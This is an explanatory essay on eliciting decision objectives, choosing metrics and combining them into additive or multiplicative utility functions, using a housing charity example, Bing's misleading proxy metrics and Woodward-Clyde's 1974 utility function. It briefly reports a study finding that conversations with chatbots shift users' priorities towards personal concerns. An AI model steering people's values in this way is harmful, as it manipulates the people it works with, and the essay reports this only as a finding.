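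One possible objection is that people tick items on a printed list because they sound sensible. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that people would be unlikely to rate padding as highly important. The low score for the irrelevant objective supports them. The Seagate case is weaker on this point, since a group can endorse a merged list without every member caring about all 39 items. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. Someone could forget five objectives and still choose the right school, if that school was also best on those five.

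### What helps people remember more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had thought too narrowly and just over a third said they had not thought hard enough. The 2008 data also showed narrow thinking. In the first study, students listed an average of 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the category they covered worst. If their omissions had been spread evenly over the categories, those averages would have been 1.8 and 1.4. A housing officer at the charity might similarly list six objectives about flats and none about debt.

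The researchers then tried several remedies. In an experiment with 158 usable participants, some MBA students got headings such as "personal costs" to write under, some got four sample objectives, and the rest got a blank page. Students with headings wrote longer lists than those with a blank page, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. Students with samples recognised 10.8 on average, and the samples may have fixed their attention on similar ideas.

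Asking for a second attempt worked better, provided that people believed they had missed something. In an experiment with 295 students, those asked only to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives. Others first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives and that the missing ones are just as important. They added 2.77 on average, or 4.87 if the instructions also asked for at least nine more objectives. Overall, the students rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

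The charity could copy this at almost no cost. Each person would list objectives alone, be told that the list probably omits about half of them, and try to double its length. They would look at headings or each other's lists only after that. Bond and colleagues suggest that group members take turns reading out one objective at a time, and that the group keep every objective named, merging those that mean the same thing.

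A language model can produce a master list in seconds, but it may be a poor one. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared objectives from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with sets that experienced decision analysts published for six decisions. They scored the model's sets from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median was 6.25 for being understandable, but only 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. For evacuating large buildings, for example, the model gave 20 objectives, many of them only means to others, and left out the risk to rescuers. A longer prompt that explained the nine properties and asked for fundamental objectives hardly helped, raising 15 of 54 scores and lowering six. Keeney, who wrote the expert set on evacuation, thought the model's lists were better than most individuals could create but unfit for evaluating the alternatives.

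Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini and would probably score higher. The charity would still need to decide which items on the list it cares about. Simon and Siebert propose a four-step procedure for combining a model with human analysts. It ends with a quality review, ideally with all the decision-makers present, according to *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* from MCI, Siebert's university.

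Board members would also do well to write their own lists before consulting a language model. They are supposed to be thinking about residents, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a model temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns. In the experiment, people spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner", while a control group read fixed AI-written considerations and couldn't reply.

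### Asking why each item matters

The next step is to ask why each item is important. An item that matters because it helps achieve another objective is a means objective, while one that matters for its own sake is probably a fundamental objective.

Suppose the facilitator asks the charity's board why it wants better-trained advisers. The board says that callers would get better advice and so end up with less debt. Less debt matters because people with unmanageable debts skip meals, turn off the heating and lie awake worrying. Nobody needs to explain why going hungry is bad, so the questions stop there. Training, shorter waits and less debt are means objectives. The same questions lead from rehousing to dry homes and then to children who can breathe properly. A good reputation with the council matters because it helps with planning permission and grants.

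The answers depend on whom the facilitator asks. In Bond and colleagues' example, one student wants knowledge only to earn a higher salary, while another enjoys having it. A tenant might say that owing money is humiliating even for people who can afford the repayments. Less humiliation would then be another fundamental objective, which the board had been treating as part of "less debt".

The board can ask why too many times. Health matters because healthy people live better, but that answer takes the board back to the sentence it started with. Keeney has two tests for where to stop. An objective should be essential, meaning that the options under consideration affect it in ways that matter, and controllable, meaning that those options include all the ways the decision-maker can influence it. Someone choosing dinner cares about their quality of life, but most ways to improve it have nothing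 to do with dinner. For the charity's yearly grant, "living better" is too broad for the same reason, while "more families rehoused" is too narrow because it matters only for what it leads to.

Stopping too early also means overlooking options. In Keeney's example, the US Environmental Protection Agency could address carbon monoxide by aiming to reduce emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure, or illness. Each aim allows more remedies than the one before, and cutting emissions is always one of them. If the charity aims for fewer days of breathing trouble instead of more house moves, it can consider putting ventilation into flats where families already live, which might help far more children for the same money.

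### A hierarchy for values and a network for causes

Keeney sorts the results into two diagrams. The hierarchy contains only fundamental objectives and breaks each one into its parts. The charity's might look like this:

- Help residents live better
  - Better health
    - fewer days of breathing trouble among children
    - fewer days of breathing trouble among adults
  - Less hardship
    - fewer people going without food or heating
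    - less worry about money
  - Closer ties with friends and relatives

The other diagram is a network of causes, with arrows from rehousing to dry homes, from dry homes to children's breathing, and so on. Children's health is part of residents' health, whereas rehousing is something the board believes will improve it. Drawing the diagrams often exposes gaps. A board that sees no arrows leading to "friends and relatives" may realise that none of its projects addresses loneliness.

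Keeping the diagrams apart also helps with Cowen's objection to futarchy, that values and beliefs are hard to separate. Asking a board member why she wants to count rehousings brings out her belief about damp and illness, which can then go in the network for a researcher or a betting market to test.

Bond and colleagues advise including only fundamental objectives in a formula that compares options, because means objectives lead to double counting. Suppose the lease would prevent 600 days of breathing trouble by moving 40 families, while an asthma clinic would prevent 900 days and move nobody. If the charity gives one point for each day prevented and 10 for each family moved, the lease scores 600 + 400 = 1,000 points and beats the clinic's 900, even though the board wanted to move families only to improve the children's health. If rehousing has other benefits, such as keeping belongings free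 of mould, the board should list them as objectives and score them directly.

A hierarchy can also contain more objectives than a formula needs. Bond and colleagues suggest that of 30 objectives the exercise produces, perhaps 19 would help in thinking up options and only five would go into the formal comparison. An objective can't affect the choice if all the remaining options do equally well on it.

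### Reaching agreement in a group

Agreeing on which objectives are fundamental is harder than merging everyone's lists, because merging doesn't require anyone to give anything up. Eden and Ackermann (2013), in *Problem structuring*, see this agreement as a negotiation, and base their conclusions on work with more than 250 organisations. They distrust published goals, which often apply to every organisation in the same sector or are unachievable with the money available. Managers frequently act on other goals they have never written down.

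Eden and Ackermann find those by asking managers which issues they are working on. Something is an issue only because it threatens an outcome that somebody wants, so a facilitator can keep asking why the issue matters until the manager names the goal. People who hesitate to state their goals will usually talk about their problems. If the charity's director spends two days a week calming angry landlords, keeping landlords willing to let to its clients is clearly one of the charity's working goals, even if the annual report doesn't mention it.

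This method also finds what Eden and Ackermann call negative goals, outcomes that people act to avoid. A publishing company's marketing department would not have thought to list "no burnout" among its goals, but the danger of exhausting its staff limited what it could do. A charity may strongly want to avoid moving a family into a home from which they are then evicted. An optimiser given only the positive goals could choose a landlord who charges low rent but often evicts tenants.

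Eden and Ackermann run workshops with software that lets participants enter their views and negotiate a shared map of how the goals affect each other. They expect people to accept a result more readily if they think they had a fair hearing. They also say that a group may not need to make every goal measurable, but should explicitly agree on that. Leaving some goals unmeasured is reasonable for managers who will interpret the goals themselves, but scheduling software would need more exact goals. Their evidence is cases from their own practice, without comparison groups. The cases are good evidence that official goals can mislead, but weaker evidence on whether these workshops lead to better decisions than other meetings would.

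*Value-Focused Thinking about Strategic Decisions at BC Hydro* (Keeney and McDaniels, 1992) describes how a utility function was built for British Columbia's electricity utility. Keeney and McDaniels drew strategic objectives from three people, refined them into a hierarchy, developed metrics and then built the function. The engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde had already built one for its own long-range goals. Keeney and McDaniels report that the results at BC Hydro guided senior planners on a range of strategic issues.

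Three people is a small number given how much each tends to forget. If each independently missed half of the relevant objectives, an eighth would be missed by all three. If they did only as well as the Seagate executives, who each named 36 per cent, all three would miss about a quarter (0.64³). Colleagues with similar jobs probably forget similar things, which would increase the share they all miss. Careful interviews can reduce it, but asking a few more people, especially customers, is an easy precaution.

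### Choosing the metrics

Keeney distinguishes natural and constructed metrics from proxies. A natural metric is a quantity people already use to measure the objective directly, like annual profit in dollars. If there isn't one, the organisation can construct a scale with a written description of each level. The charity might choose the following.

| Lowest-level objective | Metric | Type |
|---|---|---|
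| Less breathing trouble among children | Days in the year on which a child wheezed, from parents' diaries | Natural |
| Less breathing trouble among adults | The same count, from adults' own diaries | Natural |
| Fewer people going without essentials | Weeks in which someone skipped meals or left the heating off to save money | Natural |
| Less worry about money | Four described levels, from "never loses sleep over money" to "loses sleep most nights" | Constructed |
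| Closer ties with friends and relatives | Travel time from a family's new home to its old one | Proxy |

The last metric is convenient because the charity already has both addresses. But a family that moves across the city to live beside a grandmother would count as a failure.

Even natural metrics contain value judgements. In Keeney's example, an agency wants to minimise loss of life. If it counts deaths, saving a ten-year-old and saving an eighty-year-old are equally good. If it counts expected years of life lost, saving the child is worth eleven times as much (66 years against 6). The charity's count of wheezing days is the same whether one child is ill for 100 days or 100 children are ill for one day each. If the board thinks the first is worse, it needs a different metric.

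In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory ask for five properties. The charity could get each of them wrong.

| Property | What it requires | A metric that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A given result always gets the same value, and the value tells people what happened | "Homes in poor condition", with no definition of poor |
| Comprehensive | The metric covers the full range of results that matter | Hospital admissions for asthma, which miss every attack that parents treat at home |
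| Direct | The metric describes the result people care about | Dehumidifiers handed out, some of which will stay in their boxes |
| Operational | People can get the information in time and use it to make trade-offs | Extra years of healthy life by the age of 70, for children who are now six |
| Understandable | The people using the metric know what a change in it means | A damp index of 0.62 that only its designer can explain |

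These requirements can conflict. Lifelong health is closer to what the board cares about than wheezing days, but nobody can measure it before next year's grant. Data on hospital admissions are easy to obtain, whereas diaries depend on parents remembering to fill them in. The board may have to accept a metric that is slightly worse on one requirement to avoid a serious failure on another. It should at least write down what the chosen metric leaves out.

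### Goals, questions and metrics in software firms

Software firms often collect plenty of data, such as the number of defects or lines of code, without knowing what it is for. With the goal-question-metric (GQM) method, they start with a goal, write questions whose answers would show whether they are meeting it, and collect only the data that answers those questions. They also write an interpretation model, which is a rule for judging from the data whether they are meeting the goal.

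For the advice line, the goal could be to help callers keep up with essential bills. The questions could be how many callers are behind on rent when they first ring, and how many still are six months later. The metric for each is a count. Under the interpretation model, the line could meet its goal if the number behind on rent falls by at least 30 per cent. Without the questions, the charity might have measured call length because the phone system records it automatically.

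*A Deployment Process for Strategic Measurement Systems* (Kowalczyk, Barthel and colleagues, 2011) describes an extension of GQM called GQM+Strategies. Ordinary GQM doesn't explicitly connect a measurement project's goal to the whole organisation's aims, so a team can carefully measure something that the managers above it don't need. The extension links each goal to a strategy for achieving it, and each strategy to goals for the level below. At every level, a GQM model measures whether the goal and strategy are succeeding. The firm also records the assumptions behind each link.

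The full process has seven steps. The firm secures commitment and trains people, defines which departments to include, and sets the goals and metrics. It then plans who will collect which data, collects and checks the data, analyses it, and packages the results. While setting the goals, the firm looks for gaps, such as a goal with no metric or two departments whose goals conflict. If the analysis reveals more gaps, the firm changes the goals.

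Recording the assumptions is the most useful addition for an organisation like the charity. Suppose the advice line meets all its targets but residents go without heating as often as before. If the board had written down "callers who clear their rent arrears will be able to afford heating", it would know which assumption to check first. GQM still doesn't produce a utility function, because a pass-or-fail rule like the one in the example is as crude as a panel's yes or no.

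### Why people give proxies too much weight

Once an organisation has its metrics, it must decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. Proxies make this harder. Fischer and colleagues found that people tend to give a proxy more weight than their own views about the ultimate objective justify. They were testing a concern that Keeney and Howard Raiffa, another decision analyst, had raised about these judgements.

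The check is simple multiplication. Suppose the charity's board would pay £50 to spare a child one day of breathing trouble and believes that moving a family out of damp prevents 20 such days. If health is the only reason for the move, the board should pay

£50 × 20 = £1,000

for each family moved. A facilitator who asked directly about moving a family might hear £3,000. One possible explanation is that the board is treating the move as if it were the improvement in health, and forgetting that some children would have been well anyway and others will stay ill. The higher figure would lead the board to fund house moves when an asthma clinic could do more good.

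It's better to ask the board only about money and days of illness, and to ask doctors how many days a move prevents. If the doctors' estimate later falls from 20 days to eight, the value of a move falls to £400 without another argument about values. If the board does have to judge a proxy directly, comparing its answer with this calculation will show whether it is counting something else, such as ruined furniture, which would mean that the hierarchy is missing an objective.

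### When worse search results looked better

Getting a proxy's direction wrong is more serious than giving it the wrong weight. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a clear case from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was testing changes on randomly chosen users. A bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Bing's executives had long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by the obvious short-term measures the bug looked like a great success.

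Users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, so the number of queries rose. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more useful relative to the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. If Bing had treated increases in the two measures as improvements, it would have deliberately made its search results worse.

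To find a better metric, they split the number of distinct queries in a month into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends once the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, making 20 queries. If worse results reduced this to 9.5 sessions but raised the queries in each to 2.4, Bing would record 22.8 queries, an increase of 14 per cent, even though the user was starting to leave.

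Kohavi and colleagues chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, because satisfied users come back more often. They couldn't judge an experiment by its number of users, since the experimenters decide how many people see each version. They generally wanted queries per session to fall, but only if people were finding their answers, because the number also falls when people give up. Revenue remained a goal, provided that increasing it did not reduce measures such as sessions per user.

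Sessions per user is still a proxy. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count the tasks each user brought to Bing, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began. They also assumed that a better experience would eventually attract more users, an assumption their experiments couldn't test.

The charity could make the same mistake by counting calls to its advice line. The number of calls equals the number of callers, times the problems each caller brings, times the calls needed per problem. Bad advice increases the calls needed per problem, so an adviser who gives it could appear busier and more useful than the others. But the charity couldn't copy Bing's solution and try to increase the number of problems each caller brings. Someone who returns to a search engine is probably satisfied with it, but a resident who keeps calling about new debts may be worse off than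 before, even if they trust the advisers completely.

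## Combining several metrics into one utility function

The charity has a metric for each objective, which gives every project several numbers, but an optimiser needs a single one. To combine them, the board must decide how much of one metric it would give up for more of another, and whether that trade-off depends on the levels of the other metrics. An engineering firm made these decisions in the 1970s and left an unusually full record of them.

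*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how Woodward-Clyde Consultants turned a sentence of its Statement of Purpose into a utility function. The firm owned several consultancies that worked on projects such as earth dams, nuclear power plants and pipelines. It earned about $25 million in fees in 1973, and all its shareholders were senior professional staff. Its purpose was to create and maintain "an environment in which their employees can realize their personal, professional, and financial goals".

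### The weighted sum of 1972

In 1972 the chairman, Richard Woodward, appointed a committee to write a long-range plan with quantified objectives. The committee divided the purpose into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, gave each half of the weight, and kept dividing until it had twelve metrics. Retained earnings, the profit a firm keeps instead of paying out, ended up with a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The total score was a weighted sum:

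v(x) = k₁v₁(x₁) + k₂v₂(x₂) + … + k₁₂v₁₂(x₁₂)

Here xᵢ is the level of metric i, vᵢ converts that level into a value between 0 and 1, and kᵢ is the metric's weight. The weights add up to 1.

The committee used the sum to find where the firm most needed to improve. For each metric, it calculated a shortfall by multiplying the weight by the gap between the present value and the highest value it thought achievable. For example, if retained earnings had a weight of 0.12 and a value of 0.5 that could reach 1, the shortfall would be 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06.

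Keeney lists four faults in this scheme. The committee had chosen the weights without considering how much each metric could vary. It had estimated each value curve directly and separately from the others. The result was only a value function, so its averages were meaningless when a policy's results were uncertain. A plain sum also gave the committee no way to examine overlaps between objectives. The committee and the board still considered the scheme a big improvement on goals that people had only talked about.

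A fifth fault is that the "personal" goals in the firm's purpose had no branch of their own. Neither the twelve metrics nor the later list measured whether employees felt they were achieving their goals.

### From twelve metrics to ten

Keeney, working as a consultant, went through the metrics with Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firm's companies. For each metric, they asked whether they could find a better one.

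Coverage outside the US had been measured as the share of promising foreign centres that the firm covered adequately. The 1974 planning committee replaced this measure with foreign business as a percentage of US business. The committee's main reason for expanding abroad was to protect the firm from an American recession, and the new measure showed that protection more directly.

The metric for relevant experience was originally the staff's experience divided by the experience the firm needed. Nair and Keeney replaced it with the percentage of fees spent on acquiring more experience. The new metric suited a growing firm and was easy to budget for, but a useless course would raise it as much as a good one. They also had to remove this spending from the metric for professional development to avoid counting it twice.

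They dropped one metric, the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, because retained earnings and pay already covered it. They also merged two retirement plan metrics that served the same objective, which left ten metrics.

| Metric in 1974 | What it measured | Change since 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Retained earnings | Percentage of fees | None |
| Growth in the retirement plan | Annual percentage increase in its assets | Replaced two metrics |
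| Base pay | Annual percentage increase | Wider range |
| Incentive pay | Percentage of fees | None |
| US coverage | Share of promising US centres adequately covered | None |
| Non-US coverage | Foreign business as a percentage of US business | New measure |
| Services offered | Share of the required disciplines in which the firm was capable | None |
| Relevant experience | Percentage of fees spent on acquiring it | New measure |
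| Formal training | Degrees per professional | New range and curve |
| Professional development | Percentage of fees, excluding relevant experience | Narrower |

### Trade-offs that depend on something else

If each of the ten metrics could take only five levels, there would be nearly ten million possible outcomes. Nobody can compare them all, so decision analysts look for patterns in people's preferences that let them treat the metrics a few at a time.

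Two metrics are preferentially independent of the others if the trade-off between them stays the same whatever the levels of the others. Suppose the charity's board would accept five more days of wheezing to spare a family one week without heating. If it would accept this whether the family lives near its relatives or far away, that trade-off doesn't depend on closeness to relatives.

Utility independence is the corresponding condition for gambles. A metric is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the levels of the others. Under this condition, if the board prefers a certain 55 days of wheezing to an even chance of 0 or 100 when families are out of debt, it would also prefer the certain 55 when they are deep in debt.

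Nair and Keeney tried splitting base pay into three metrics, one each for senior principals, junior principals and associates, and candidates to become associates, but the metrics were clearly not independent. The amount of retained earnings Nair would give up to raise the candidates' pay depended on what the other two groups were getting. If the others were getting large rises, it seemed fair to give up more so that the candidates could catch up.

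They could have built a small additive function for the three groups, since the trade-off between any two didn't depend on the third. Instead they went back to a single figure for base pay and relied on committee members to keep fairness in mind. This is reasonable when people will interpret the figure, but an optimiser that received only the overall rise could give most of it to the senior principals without lowering its score.

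Base pay and incentive pay also overlapped a little, because both reward work. After considerable checking, Nair and Keeney accepted that the two were approximately independent. Nair eventually judged that every pair of metrics in the new list was preferentially independent of the others within the ranges the firm was considering.

The last check was whether retained earnings was utility independent of the other nine metrics, and it was. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, had shown that conditions like these leave only two possible forms for the whole function, and that the number of assumptions needed is the same as the number of metrics. For Woodward-Clyde, these were nine pairs that each included retained earnings, plus the condition on gambles. The additive form is

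u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + k₁₀u₁₀(x₁₀)

and the multiplicative form is

1 + k·u(x) = [1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)] × … × [1 + k·k₁₀·u₁₀(x₁₀)]

Each uᵢ is a utility function for a single metric, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The kᵢ are the weights again, and k without a subscript is a constant that determines how the metrics interact. Nair had to provide the curves and weights to choose between the forms.

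### A curve from four gambles

Retained earnings could range from 0 to 8 per cent of fees, so Keeney gave 0 per cent a utility of 0 and 8 per cent a utility of 1. For each of several 50-50 gambles, Nair then named the guaranteed level that would be equally good.

| Even chance of | Equally good for certain | Utility of the certain level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 8% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0% or 2% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
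| 2% or 8% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 4% or 8% | 5.5% | 0.875 |

Each utility is halfway between the utilities of the gamble's two results. In the third row, for example, 2 per cent has a utility of 0.5 and 8 per cent has a utility of 1, so 4 per cent gets 0.75. As a check, Nair compared a guaranteed 4 per cent with a three-in-four chance of 8 per cent and otherwise nothing, and found them equally good, as the curve predicts.

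Nair was strongly averse to risk, and considered a certain 2 per cent just as good as the first gamble, which would produce 4 per cent on average. The curve therefore rises steeply and then flattens, with the first two percentage points worth as much as the next six.

### Setting the weights

Nair then imagined all ten metrics at their worst levels, with the firm able to move just one to its best. The first choice was retained earnings, so that metric has the largest weight. Formal training came second. Repeating the choice for the remaining metrics put all ten weights in order.

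Nine trade-off questions turned the order into ratios of weights. In one, Nair compared two situations that differed only in retained earnings and the retirement plan. The first had no retained earnings but the best growth in the retirement plan, 30 per cent a year. The second had the worst retirement plan, and Nair had to say what level of retained earnings would make it as good as the first. Nair chose 3 per cent, which has a utility of 0.66 on the retained earnings curve, so the weight of the retirement plan is 0.66 times that of retained earnings.

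Ratios don't settle the size of the weights, and Keeney describes the question that does as difficult. Nair had to choose between two options:

- retained earnings at 8 per cent and everything else at its worst, for certain
- a gamble that would put all ten metrics at their best with probability p, and otherwise all ten at their worst

By trial and error, Nair found that the options were equally good at p = 0.67. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, so the gamble's expected utility is 0.67. Only retained earnings contributes to the utility of the certain option, so its weight must also be 0.67. The weight of the retirement plan is then 0.66 × 0.67 = 0.44, and the ten weights add up to 4.505.

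This total rules out the additive form. When every metric is at its best, each uᵢ equals 1, so an additive function gives the sum of the weights, 4.505, but the best outcome must score 1. With the same ratios between the weights, the additive form would have fitted only if Nair had answered about 0.15 instead of 0.67. That answer would mean Nair considered having retained earnings alone at its best only as good as a 15 per cent chance of having every metric at its best.

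The multiplicative form can accommodate the larger weights. Setting every metric to its best gives

1 + k = (1 + k·k₁) × … × (1 + k·k₁₀)

and Keeney solved this for k. Any ten weights with this total put k between −1 and −0.997.

### What a constant near −1 does

Suppose retained earnings and the retirement plan are both at their best and the other eight metrics are at their worst. The other eight drop out of the formula, which leaves

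u = 0.67 + 0.44 + k × 0.67 × 0.44

With k close to −1, this comes to about 0.815 instead of 1.11. The best retirement plan adds 0.44 when the firm has no retained earnings, but only about 0.145 when retained earnings are at their best.

The formula makes the metrics substitutes, since having more of one makes the other less valuable. Keeney describes this as a high level of complementarity among preferences, but complements, such as a lamp and a bulb, make each other more valuable. Keeney's explanation also fits substitutes, because the committee generally felt that a firm with high retained earnings could "take care of" its other objectives later.

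The difference affects which gambles the firm should take. Two coin tosses show how. In the first, heads puts both retained earnings and the retirement plan at their best, and tails puts both at their worst. In the second, heads puts only retained earnings at their best, and tails only the retirement plan, with the other metric at its worst. Each metric has an even chance of reaching its best level in either toss, so an additive function would rate the tosses equally. With Woodward-Clyde's weights, the first toss is worth 0.41 and the second 0.56, because the second guarantees that one metric reaches its best level.

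A charity might have the opposite preference. A dry flat that a family can't afford to heat may not stay dry, and heating does little for a flat with water coming through the wall. If dryness alone and heating alone were each worth 0.2, and these were the only two metrics, both together would still have to score 1. Zamora, Garrison and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA*, give the formula for the constant when there are only two metrics:

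k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁ × k₂) = (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 15

A positive constant makes the metrics complements. The first coin toss would then be worth 0.5 and the second 0.2. Zamora and colleagues, who studied how health insurers choose which medicines to cover, argue that health and spending power should be either complements or independent. If the two are substitutes, the amount an insurer should pay for a health gain can move in inconsistent directions as income or disease severity changes.

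Usage in health research may help to explain the confusion over the word "complements". *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research includes a summary using "preference complementarity" for cases where two impairments together reduce utility by less than the sum of their separate effects. The term is correct for losses. If going deaf reduces utility less for someone who is already blind, then hearing adds more utility for someone who can see, so sight and hearing are complements. A negative constant therefore means complements in a formula for losses, but substitutes in a formula for gains such as Keeney's.

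A Japanese health survey that measured losses produced almost the same numbers. In *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) fitted the multiplicative form to eight aspects of health. The weights added up to 4.50 and the constant was −0.998. The worst level of vision alone gave a loss of 0.58 and the worst level of hearing alone a loss of 0.46, so the two together gave a loss of about 0.77 rather than their sum, 1.04.

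To test their function, Noto and colleagues asked a separate group of 263 people to value 53 health states directly, then compared the answers with the function's scores. Agreement was 0.742, where 1 is perfect. The multiplicative form can therefore predict people's overall judgements fairly well, at least for averages over a large group. Woodward-Clyde had no comparable test.

### How much rested on one answer

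Since all ten weights depended on the answer of 0.67, Keeney calculated what other answers would have implied. One calculation showed that, with the weights Nair chose, an outcome in which every metric has a utility of 0.5 scores at least 0.92. The firm should therefore prefer that outcome to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best result on every metric and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. Nair considered the implications and kept the answer.

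The answer did change with the period the metrics covered. Nair's probability was 0.75 when each metric described a single year and 0.67 when it described an average over three years. A firm with plenty of cash can make up for one bad year, but cash compensates less for several years of low pay and no training. The charity should likewise decide whether its metrics describe one grant year or five before it asks the board for weights.

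Nair repeated the whole procedure with the other members of the 1974 committee, and minor changes produced a consensus function. An organisation whose members disagreed more would need a rule for combining their answers.

The board used the function to help its officers communicate and to support their professional intuition, and didn't intend to follow it blindly. The formula could also help the firm divide its income, because pay, retained earnings and training all came out of the same fees. When the firm reorganised into five regional divisions in late 1974, many directors considered whether the change would improve performance on the listed metrics. They judged this themselves using the list without the formula, which software could not have done.

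One participant told Keeney that trade-off decisions had always felt "somewhat fuzzy" and that the explicit questions helped considerably. This is good evidence that people found the process useful, but little evidence about whether the firm made better decisions. Keeney, who had helped to build the function, doesn't compare decisions made with and without it.

### Why a weight needs a range

Most organisations use a simpler model, the additive one. Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, describe it as the most common in this kind of analysis. Each weight in the model is the value of moving a metric from one end of its range to the other, though people tend to misread it as the importance of the objective.

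Suppose a clinic compares plans on cost, from £0 to £100,000, and waiting time, from 0 to 10 days. Its manager scores each metric linearly across its range and gives each a weight of 0.5. The full range of cost then counts as much as the full range of waiting time, so cutting the wait by 10 days is worth £100,000, or £10,000 per day.

Now suppose the slowest plan drops out and the manager shortens the waiting range to 0 to 5 days. If the weights stay the same, £100,000 is worth five days of waiting, so the price of a day doubles from £10,000 to £20,000, even though nobody has decided that waiting is worse than before. To keep the price at £10,000, the manager would have to change the weights to two thirds for cost and one third for waiting.

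This was the first fault on Keeney's list. If the 1972 committee had known only that retained earnings had a weight of 0.12 and base pay 0.09, it could not have worked out how much of one to exchange for the other. It also needed the ranges, which were 0 to 8 per cent of fees for retained earnings and a rise of 0 to 20 per cent for base pay.

Putting metrics on a common scale doesn't make them equally valuable, so equal weights are an assumption like any other. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (van de Poll, 2026) studies practices that help one part of an organisation and hurt another, such as an approval step that prevents errors but delays customers. The paper adds up each practice's effects on a set of normalised performance indicators, and points out that normalising the indicators doesn't establish what they are worth.

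One of the paper's constructed examples shows how much the assumption matters. Practice A improves the first indicator by 3 and worsens the second by 2, while practice B improves the first by 1.5 and the second by 1. With equal weights of one, B scores 2.5 and A scores 1. But if the first indicator should carry more than two thirds of the total weight, A is better. An organisation that normalises its indicators and adds them up would choose B without discussing how much each indicator is worth.

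Swing weighting accounts for each metric's range by having people judge the value of moving from the worst plausible result to the best. The charity's board would imagine a project with the worst plausible result on every metric, then choose the metric it would most like to move to its best plausible result. That move gets 100 points, and the board scores the other moves relative to it. The scores might look like this:

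| Move from worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A child wheezes on 10 days a year instead of 60 | 100 | 0.42 |
| A household goes without essentials for 0 weeks instead of 20 | 80 | 0.33 |
| Someone never loses sleep over money, instead of most nights | 40 | 0.17 |
| A family lives 10 minutes from its old home instead of 60 | 20 | 0.08 |

Each metric's weight is its points divided by the total of 240. Nair asked the same kind of ranking question but fixed the largest weight with a gamble instead of dividing by the total. Dividing by the total assumes that the metrics simply add up, so the board should try the coin-toss comparison on a few pairs first.

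The board can also check the weights by converting them back into trade-offs. With straight-line scores, each week without essentials lowers utility by 0.33/20 ≈ 0.0167 and each day of wheezing lowers it by 0.42/50 ≈ 0.0083, so a week without essentials is as bad as two days of wheezing. If the board finds this absurd, it should change its points.

### Splitting an objective to make it count for more

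Weights also depend on how an organisation divides up its objectives. People can give an objective more total weight when it is listed as several parts than when it is listed as one, even though the information is the same. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, reviews research on this "splitting bias".

Suppose the charity's board would divide 100 points equally between health and hardship. If the form splits health into children's health and adults' health, members who spread their points evenly across the three objectives will give health 67 points in total. This can happen unintentionally, but people could also exploit it. Marttunen and colleagues note that participants often want to include objectives that favour the option they already prefer, and splitting an objective would be another way to help that option.

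Something similar may have happened at Woodward-Clyde. In 1972, the two retirement metrics together had 15 per cent of the total weight. After they were merged, the single metric had about 10 per cent. The bias would predict a fall, but the metric's range and the method of setting weights had also changed, so merging the metrics may not have caused it.

Weighting from the top down, as the 1972 committee did, limits the problem. A board that first gives health half of the weight can then divide health into any number of parts without changing its total weight. But Marttunen and colleagues warn that weighting by levels has other problems, including that people tend to neglect the ranges. "Health" at the top of a hierarchy has no range of its own, so the board would have to look at the metrics underneath to know what it was weighting. A safer approach is to set the weights both ways and discuss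 any large difference.

Duplicate metrics cause double counting, just as means objectives do. Van de Poll notes that an extra copy of an indicator can distort the total unless the organisation adjusts the weights. For example, if the charity added "nights a child woke up coughing" to its list, it should lower the weight on days of wheezing. Marttunen and colleagues suggest checking for such overlaps by how closely the metrics correlate across the options.

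### Whether one function can be acceptable

Some critics reject combining metrics at all. Richard de Neufville, in a lecture at MIT, argues that it is unrealistic to expect people to accept a single scale for a system with many purposes. A hospital wants fewer deaths, fewer after-effects for cancer patients and lower costs, and putting these on one scale would require a dollar value for a life. De Neufville accepts that analysts can write down weights, but calls them assumptions that hold over a limited range at best. For example, a hungry person cares most about food but, once fed, cares more about shelter.

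An additive utility function can handle the example of food and shelter. If each has a curve that flattens as the amount increases, the function will favour food for the hungry and shelter for the fed. Nair's curve for retained earnings has this shape, since the first two points are worth as much as the next six. Cases like base pay are harder, because a third metric changes the trade-off between two others. Analysts can then redefine the metrics or use a more complicated formula, but only if they notice the problem.

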